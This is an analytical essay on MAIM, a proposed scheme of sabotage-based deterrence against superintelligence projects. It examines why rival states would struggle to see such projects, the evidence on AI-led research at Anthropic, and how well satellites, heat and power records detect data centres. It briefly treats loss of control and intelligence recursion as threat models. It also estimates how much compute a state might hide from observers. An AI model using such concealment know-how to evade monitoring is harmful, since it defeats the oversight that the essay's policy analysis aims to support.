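# How Hidden AI Projects Weaken Deterrence by Sabotage

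## What the schemes propose and what they require a state to see

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between great powers. Under MAIM, a state that sought sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put the idea forward in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed Scale AI at the time, which supplies data for training AI systems.

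The scheme depends on what states can find out about one another. A state cannot sabotage a project it has not found, and a government that expects its project to stay hidden has less reason to hold back. A state that misreads what it sees may also attack a project that posed no threat. Observability is the usual term for how well one state can learn the existence, location, purpose and progress of another's AI projects. Much of the dispute over MAIM is about how observable these projects are and how long they will remain so.

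### What frontier training needs

A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly. The processing power this takes is called compute. Analysts count it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

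A single chip would need centuries to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. Developers therefore link many thousands of chips in data centres, which can draw as much electricity as a town and give off nearly all of it as heat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, puts the hardware for frontier work at billions of dollars and argues that the buildings are too large and too hot to move easily underground, out of reach of an ordinary missile strike.

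The other ingredients leave less of a trace. Frontier training needs skilled researchers and the methods they devise, and neither shows up in a satellite image. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the finished weights fit in a file that a thief can copy. Developers also keep improving a model after the main training run, through further training ("post-training") and software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. The chips that train models can also run finished ones for paying customers, so an observer who sees a large data centre can infer that someone could train a frontier model there, but not that anyone is doing so.

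### Why a state might fear a rival's success

The fear starts with the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja call fully autonomous AI research and development "intelligence recursion". Today, AI assists human researchers. If each generation of systems designed a better one at machine speed, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up.

The possible uses of such a lead are speculative but worth taking seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the main worries in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A superintelligence might locate and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would neutralise the adversary's nuclear deterrent. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could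 thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

Loss of control is a second reason for alarm. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can undermine its rivals' security, or loses control and endangers every state, including itself. A rival has grounds to intervene in either case.

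None of this follows if the gap between the leading states stays small. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in April 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model if it wanted one. But six months would matter much more during a recursion than it does now, as defenders of MAIM stress.

The signs so far are mixed on whether the United States and China are set on racing to build advanced AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues see a strong narrative of a race in the United States but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

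### The proposal and its ladder

The idea of enforcing limits on AI by force predates MAIM. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for ending all large training runs, including those by governments and militaries, capping the compute anyone may use to train a system and lowering that cap over time, and tracking every AI chip sold. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside an agreement on these limits building a cluster of such chips, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

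Yudkowsky's airstrike would enforce a treaty, and a building full of chips would be enough to trigger it. MAIM can begin without a treaty. Each state acts for its own security, and the red line, the activity meant to trigger a response, is something that happens inside the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest the intelligence recursion as the red line. Ordinary AI development could continue, so their scheme would sacrifice far less than Yudkowsky's but be a good deal harder to police.

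Their argument is roughly that no great power can trust a rival with sole possession of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful use. They also argue that frontier projects are easy to disrupt at present, because they need huge installations and fragile supply chains and because most laboratories have lax security. They conclude that threatened states will be both willing and able to intervene, and that a government that foresees this will not pursue sole possession, or will pursue it more slowly.

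The threatened actions escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn what a rival is building and where it might be weak. Next come "maiming attacks", the paper's term for attacks that disable a rival's AI project. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), lists them in order: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and, beyond these, broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, adds the killing of leading researchers and, at the extreme, nuclear detonations. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

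Abecassis gives two reasons for climbing the ladder slowly. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker can try a mild measure to find out what it achieves, which is uncertain beforehand. Both reasons assume that the attacker can tell what has happened on the other side after each step. The lower rungs also matter for safety. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

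MAIM's proponents do not expect it to be stable without upkeep. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states make their escalation ladders known, tie the sabotage of AI to concrete national security interests, discuss red lines with one another, and adopt transparency and verification measures, meaning agreed ways to check each other's declarations. They also want states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The Center for AI Safety adds that data centres should be located away from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to widen into a general conflict. Some of this is ordinary crisis management, but the advice on transparency and hardening amounts to asking each great power to deliberately keep its most valuable projects visible and open to attack for as long as the regime lasts.

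### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the MAIM paper was describing how states will behave or advising how they should. A commenter on their essay, who uses "we" when discussing the MAIM paper, concedes that it could have been clearer and separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states already have the means to watch and cripple any rival project that needs vast, centralised compute, and an incentive to do so when the gap in capabilities grows large. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even if AI comes to need less compute or less concentrated compute, or if projects adopt heavier security. States might even agree to keep their compute centralised for this purpose.

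Anyone who makes the second claim in this form accepts that the first may stop being true. Hidden projects would make the first claim false, because it is a description. The second is a recommendation, and to follow it states would have to solve the problem of hidden projects by agreement or pressure.

Delaney estimates the probability of the descriptive claim, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. He gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Given that, he gives about a 60% chance that China acts and delays American AI development by at least six months. Given both, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore roughly 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6).

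The figures are one analyst's judgement and are weak evidence on their own. His reasons are more useful. He supports the first premise by citing China's capacity for espionage, the weak security of American projects, and an expectation that progress will be slow enough for China to notice. He is therefore already assuming that China is fairly well informed, and a secret American project would lower his estimate. He treats as a separate question whether a MAIM regime, once in place, would survive for years without some country attempting a secret breakout. He thinks the answer depends crucially on verification.

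### Prevention, denial and punishment

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers each hold enough well-protected weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. MAD works through retaliation, whereas under MAIM the saboteur moves first. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, and they compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call it preemption, but strategists commonly reserve that word for a strike against an imminent attack, and speak of a preventive strike when the aim is to stop a rival from gaining a future capability.

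Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and think MAIM lacks four of them: an unmistakable trigger, clear sight of the threat, reliable attribution of attacks, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three uncertain: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the technology would stay under its owners' control.

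Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this holds a preventive scheme to the standards of a retaliatory one. Sabotage can deter, they say, even if the victim never learns who did it. This is a fair reply on attribution and on the survival of retaliatory forces, but it does not answer the objection about visibility. Prevention needs better intelligence than retaliation does, because a government under MAD has to detect missiles in flight, while under MAIM it has to recognise a threat that is still a research programme, in buildings that may also serve millions of ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor observability raises the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are probably right, but it is still a weakness in a scheme that relies on states threatening projects they can see.

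Abecassis distinguishes two kinds of deterrence by the harm they threaten. Deterrence by denial makes the unwanted act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would go badly. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, so that even a successful aggressor ends up worse off; his example is economic sanctions. MAIM is mainly a threat of denial, since a maiming attack aims to stop the project. It becomes a threat of punishment near the top of the ladder, where the targets have nothing to do with AI.

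To deny a rival its project, a state needs to know where the project is and which parts are essential. It needs only to be convinced that the rival has crossed the line in order to punish it, because the locations of targets such as ports and power grids are already known. Abecassis, drawing on the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, notes that credible threats of denial tend to be more stable and less escalatory than threats of punishment. Poor intelligence on a rival's projects would therefore push a state towards threats of punishment, which are more dangerous.

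### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis uses the same literature to derive seven conditions that successful deterrence must meet. Only the second mentions monitoring, but several of the others rely on it.

| Abecassis's condition | Dependence on observation |
|---|---|
| 1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | None directly; this turns on how AI develops and where states draw the line |
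| 2. The deterrer can monitor the red line | Complete |
| 3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly | Partial; both sides must be able to recognise the activity in question |
| 4. The deterrer's capability is credible | Strong; it must find its targets and judge the damage |
| 5. The deterrer's will is credible | Partial; leaders want good evidence before they run a grave risk |
| 6. The threat outweighs the possible gains | Partial; a rival discounts the threat by its chance of escaping notice |
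| 7. The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | None |

The fifth condition, resolve, depends partly on evidence of what a rival is doing. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they allow that either might risk war if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in capability.

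Condition six shows the same dependence from the rival's side. A government that thinks its project has an even chance of staying hidden will discount the threatened harm by half. On MAIM's own premises, that government stands to gain something like permanent security or dominance, so the remaining half may be far too little to deter it.

Abecassis considers MAIM's main flaw to be its lack of clear red lines that outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that an intelligence recursion would last months or years and that somewhat ambiguous threats can also deter.

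### Five things a state must learn

To make the threat work and aim it correctly, a state has to learn that a project exists, what it is for, how close it is to the red line, where its vital parts are, and, if the state attacks, whether the attack worked. At each step, the state can raise a false alarm about a dangerous project that does not exist or miss one that does.

The most basic of these is the project's existence. Wildeford and Delaney mention that advances in distributed computing, or concealed data centres, might let a project proceed in relative secrecy. Analysts who closely watched every large site they knew of would then see nothing unusual and would report, consistent with their evidence, that nothing was happening.

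The purpose of a project may be unclear even when the project is in plain view. For example, a company might train a stronger programming model for its customers. Abecassis points out that such a model would probably also be better at AI development, even if the company did not intend it. A foreign agency with a complete inventory of the company's chips could not tell from the inventory whether the project was a commercial product or the first stage of a recursion, and the company itself might not have decided.

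Progress is even harder to observe, because the developers are often unsure of it themselves. They cannot reliably predict how capable the next model will be, and post-training can raise the abilities of one they already have. If an agency steals a full set of test results in March, those results may badly understate what the model can do by June. The tests are weak measures in any case. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting" and describe present assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate.

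A state must also know where to strike. A project's vital parts include its chips, power supply, model weights and the people who know how to use those weights, and these need not be in one place. If developers copy a model's weights to another site, a missile strike the next day could destroy the hall where they trained it without ending the project.

Finally, a state must learn whether its attack worked. Abecassis notes that developers follow a model's performance closely during training and can return to a version saved before the damage. If a state corrupts a rival's training run and then sees the data centre go quiet for a week, the project may have collapsed, or the engineers may be restoring an earlier copy. An attacker that wrongly assumes it has succeeded will stop too soon, while one that wrongly assumes it has failed may go on to a physical strike against a project it has already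 disabled.

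## Why the dangerous threshold is hard to see from outside

A developer could cross MAIM's proposed red line, a fully autonomous intelligence recursion, inside a data centre whose owner and location are public. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. If the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

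Little of this would be visible from outside, since the copies could run on the same chips that ran ordinary experiments the week before. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts the problem with the first Soviet atomic test. British and American weather aircraft detected that test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the result until they saw further intelligence. The essay concludes that nothing like those filters is likely to exist for the first superintelligence or the start of a self-improvement loop. Detection may be even harder than this contrast suggests, because a nuclear test is a single event, while autonomy in research is a matter of degree, spread over thousands of tasks.

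### What a company can measure about itself

The most direct attempt so far to measure that autonomy comes from inside a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index grades research tasks on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says the AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

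Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

A recursion corresponds to AL5, so by its own account Anthropic has not begun one. But Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with some independence, were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That is three times the 10,000 copies that Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined, although today's agents are surely less capable than the imagined ones. Even an outsider who learned the number of agents would not know how much their human supervisors contribute, which determines whether the work counts as a recursion.

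Even Anthropic has to estimate how much of its work AI systems do. Tecnoandroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July the company sampled 20% of activities each week, and an AI agent built on Claude classified 15,000 tasks using internal records, including Slack messages. The rise in AI's share from under 1% to 26% is probably too steep to be an artefact of the grading. But a foreign analyst cannot reproduce the figure, and it would be hard to say whether 26% at another laboratory meant the same thing.

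### What invited evaluators could and could not establish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has since had much closer access than a foreign government could count on. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it interviewed Anthropic staff and worked with data the company supplied on training, compute and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, an estimate it also called very uncertain.

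That range is wide enough to affect a decision about sabotage. At 1.3, AI is a useful research tool, while at 3 a rival gains three years of progress in one. Eleven weeks of cooperation from the company did not settle which figure is closer to the truth. METR also had doubts about its own method, according to Infobae. The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

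The public saw less than METR did. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. This seems a fair reason, but it is awkward for MAIM because the evidence that would best show a rival how close a laboratory is to a recursion would also help that rival start its own.

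### Released models lag behind internal ones

Most outsiders can test only the models that a company releases. A laboratory may finish a model, use it in its own research for months, and release it late or never. METR found three such models at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, and had released none of them when METR reported in November.

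In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could defend the view that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but that the internal results rule this out. The numbers only partly support him, because the internal models strengthened a signal that Anthropic had already found. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR raised the estimate to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) by including newer, unreleased models. A foreign agency with access only to public models could reasonably have concluded that nothing much had changed.

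Official disclosures can also understate how fast AI development is moving. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Part of the gap between August's "not yet twice" and November's "about twice" may come from the months in between and from a different way of measuring, but an analyst who relied on the public report would still have underestimated the acceleration.

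Companies now publish less of the basic information that outsiders relied on to judge a model's scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1* (2026) finds that the most capable models are the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data volume or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

Even full access to a model does not guarantee an accurate measure of its capabilities. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The uncertainty range extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited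 test data. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust. Harder tests help only briefly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) observes that evaluations designed to last for years become saturated within months.

### Why counting chips is not enough

An agency that cannot see the research can still use the physical signs of chips and data centres to estimate how capable a rival's models are. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that developers put into a model and its score on standard benchmarks, with steady improvement as compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. So a model with a thousand times the compute of another will almost certainly be better. The correlation is much less help in deciding which of two rivals with similar data centres is ahead, or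 whether one of them has just found a better method.

Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He calls chips, compute and data centres MAIM's "big three" observables, but argues that new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. He worries that American analysts might see China stockpile advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, or might miss a powerful new architecture altogether.

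Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He says that it cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure, and that its developers partly credited better algorithms. He gives no cost figure, and the price of a training run usually leaves out failed experiments, salaries and buying the chips. The example therefore shows that DeepSeek was efficient, but not exactly how much such a model costs to create.

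It is also uncertain how much R1 surprised American intelligence. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers. The Cipher Brief inferred that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to give a warning. That may be right, but the officials could also have been surprised because they had not read or believed their briefings, and Arnold says only that R1 "possibly" shocked the intelligence community. Even so, the policymakers' surprise matters because R1's maker chose to publish it, and a hidden model would probably be harder to notice.

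METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence for Arnold's argument than R1 is. The pace of progress had roughly doubled, and The Indian Express reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An observer who tracked only how fast Anthropic's training runs were growing would have had no reason to suspect the acceleration.

The experiments behind new algorithms can be very small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an earlier study of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Scher calls that amount effectively undetectable, but adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a laboratory that wants to push the frontier has to run bigger tests, which are easier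 to notice. The extent to which compute limits frontier research overall is not publicly established.

An agency could also track the researchers themselves. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, few enough for an agency to follow many of them. But AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, so tracking researchers reveals less as AI systems take over the work, which is also when a project gets closer to the red line.

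### Crossing a line by small steps

Even perfect information would not settle when a project had crossed the dangerous threshold. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, compares the problem to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. He expects AI's help to researchers to increase smoothly. The Anthropic index fits that expectation, with AI-led work rising by an average of about four percentage points a month between February and August 2026. No single month's rise looks like a reason to risk a war, and Anthropic could reach 60% or 90% AI-led work in the same way.

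Anthropic describes its own path to automation as gradual. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports on a company chart that runs from purely human programming, through simple chatbots, to systems that could one day train themselves entirely. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers first check every change, then a sample, and then only the changes another AI flags, nobody can name the day the research became fully autonomous.

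Even a numerical threshold can leave people disagreeing about whether a company has crossed it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In a filing before its public share offering, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reads the same evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Well-informed people therefore disagree about a threshold the company wrote for itself, and rival governments would have to settle a similar question with less data and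 more suspicion.

### How much time a recursion would leave

After a recursion begins, a rival has to receive a report of it, assess whether the report is true, decide what to do, act, and check whether the action worked. Whether it has time to do all this depends on how fast the recursion runs. Suppose the first credible report takes four weeks to arrive, the decision takes three, and sabotaging the project and checking the result takes four more. The eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic are a rough guide to how long the assessment would take. An intelligence agency would have more staff than METR, but it would not have been invited in.

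| Step | Time taken | Six-week recursion | Nine-month recursion (39 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credible report | 4 weeks | 2 weeks left | 35 weeks left |
| Assessment | 11 weeks | Ended 9 weeks earlier | 24 weeks left |
| Decision | 3 weeks | Ended 12 weeks earlier | 21 weeks left |
| Sabotage and check | 4 weeks | Ended 16 weeks earlier | 17 weeks left |

In the six-week case, dropping the assessment would not be enough, because the remaining steps take eleven weeks. Even a government that had approved the attack in advance and launched it on the first report, without confirmation, would need eight weeks and finish two weeks too late. In the nine-month case, the full process takes 22 weeks and finishes with 17 weeks to spare. But if the recursion speeds up research tenfold, the rival will have made more than four years' worth of progress at the old pace during those 22 weeks. The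 project that the saboteurs reach may be much more capable, and better defended, than the one they first detected.

Estimates of the time from recursion to superintelligence range from minutes to years. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would take minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the process. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A speed-up of about two, mostly with humans still directing the work, fits a process of months better than one of days. But this is weak evidence because it predates any recursion, and METR had little confidence in its finding that there was no major bottleneck for the coming twelve months.

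A gradual approach to full autonomy gives some warning. An agency that follows the rise of AI-led research can assess the leading laboratories and prepare its options before anyone reaches that point, which would shorten the first steps in the table. But the agency would see the same signs at every laboratory on this path, including those that intend to stop before full autonomy.

### Can a vague red line deter?

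Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also constrain behaviour with imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, but they think governments can start with a loose line and clarify it through continuing talks. If talks fail, a rival would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

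The vagueness in these examples differs from the problem for MAIM, which is that the facts themselves are in doubt. If an attack blacked out half of the United States, everyone would know within minutes that something had happened, and the only doubt would be how Washington would respond. A court that decides whether someone acted reasonably can first compel both sides to produce evidence. But a rival does not know whether a recursion has taken place, and talks about where the line lies will not help it find out.

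Ambiguity about a rival's reaction could still restrain a cautious government. If American leaders did not know how Beijing would react to a laboratory where AI led 80% of the research, they might order the laboratory to stay well below that level. But they would have to believe that Beijing would learn the figure. China learned something about one American company when Anthropic voluntarily disclosed such a figure in 2026, but the disclosure did not help Washington assess any Chinese company.

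Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, transparency measures would let states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. The original paper proposes threatening sabotage to obtain such measures. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would have to threaten to respond to something it cannot see without the transparency it is demanding. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

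States can partly escape this circle by responding to secrecy itself. A refusal to allow inspection is easy to observe, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that brushed aside requests for transparency while hardening its projects would confirm its belligerent intentions. But developers also have ordinary reasons to refuse. Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the published report of an evaluator it had invited, to protect its trade secrets and avoid speeding up its competitors. A company with those worries would be very unlikely to open the same files to inspectors from a rival state, whether or not it was near a recursion.

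## How much compute a state could hide

An intelligence agency that cannot get inside a rival's laboratory can still look for outside signs of a large AI project, such as its electricity use, heat and chip purchases. Smaller projects leave fainter signs, and below some size an outside observer will probably miss them. This matters only if a project that small could do something a rival should fear.

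### What a data centre shows from outside

A large site is easiest to follow during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses publicly available images to track a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by its statement. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show how many rows of racks the builders plan to install.

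Analysts can also take rough measurements of a finished site from overhead images. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, houses about 200,000 chips. By counting its cooling equipment, analysts can estimate its power capacity at 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The images also show a substation about as big as a neighbouring one with a planned capacity of 150 MW, and the local utility later said it expected to supply another 150 MW. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines on the site, though xAI's permits covered only 15.

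Both cases were easy because the analysts knew where to look and nobody was trying to hide the building. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images a poor way to find unknown data centres. Even very large halls may look too much like other industrial buildings to tell apart, and some Amazon designs may show no clear cooling equipment. Images of a finished hall also don't show the chips inside.

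Cooling equipment is the best clue when it is visible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how this clue changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, less than a third of a football pitch. It stands out because it needs the kind of cooling plant that normally serves much larger buildings.

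| Size of site | Continuous power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them |
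| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | Not at all: 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

Heat may become a more useful sign of data centres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks these would probably show warm roofs, chillers and substations. This could help an analyst tell a working data centre from an empty one, which is hard to do with ordinary images. But factories are warm too, and nobody has yet shown how small a data centre the satellite can detect.

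Electricity records would show a data centre as a load that stays nearly flat day and night. At 10 MW, a search for such loads would produce a list of possible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, probably an undercount, and smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. At 1 MW the list would also include large hospitals and cold stores, and at 0.1 MW it would include millions of customers in the United States alone. The rival's utilities hold the records, so a foreign agency would need their cooperation or a spy. A site with its own generators would not appear in the records, although large generators are themselves visible, as the Memphis turbines were.

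Other sensors must be close to their target. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the rival's airspace. Instruments that detect the vibration of cooling machinery must be placed near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Most of the network traffic that would reveal a training run stays inside the site.

A site that looks unremarkable from above can still be found through its suppliers and staff. Building permits, sales records and company documents can lead to it, and one misplaced invoice or one technician who talks can expose a site with 100 chips as easily as one with 100,000. Smaller sites buy less and employ fewer people, so they leave fewer of these traces, but there is no fixed size below which they leave none.

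### How firm is the 10 MW limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW and may fail below that. They admit that the figure rests on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a classifier, a program that sorts images by whether they show a data centre. It detected every site above 10 MW and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies, with better images and more analysts, may well do better.

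But recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than finding one in a country. Suppose an agency runs a similar program over a million buildings and it wrongly flags one in a thousand. The agency then has a thousand false leads to check against other sources before it can act on any of them. This probably explains why the Federation of American Scientists is much more cautious about searching from scratch. The 10 MW figure is best understood as the size above which an analyst looking at the right building will probably recognise it as a data centre, if nobody has disguised it.

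A state could hide more compute by deliberately concealing it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that an observer could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this range as very uncertain. It rests on judgement because no one has publicly tested how well a determined state can hide a data centre of that size.

More broadly, they argue that as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, the first part of an arms-control agreement to become impractical would be finding chips that a state never declared, which gets harder with every reduction. An agreement also has to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work and bring newly made chips under monitoring. Inspectors can still watch chips whose location they know and follow new ones out of the few factories able to make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024),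 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

This is a problem for MAIM in its basic form. A state that relies on sabotage without an agreement has no inspectors in its rival's data centres and no shared register of chips, so it has to depend on searching for hidden sites, the method that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

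### Why an untraced chip is not a hidden one

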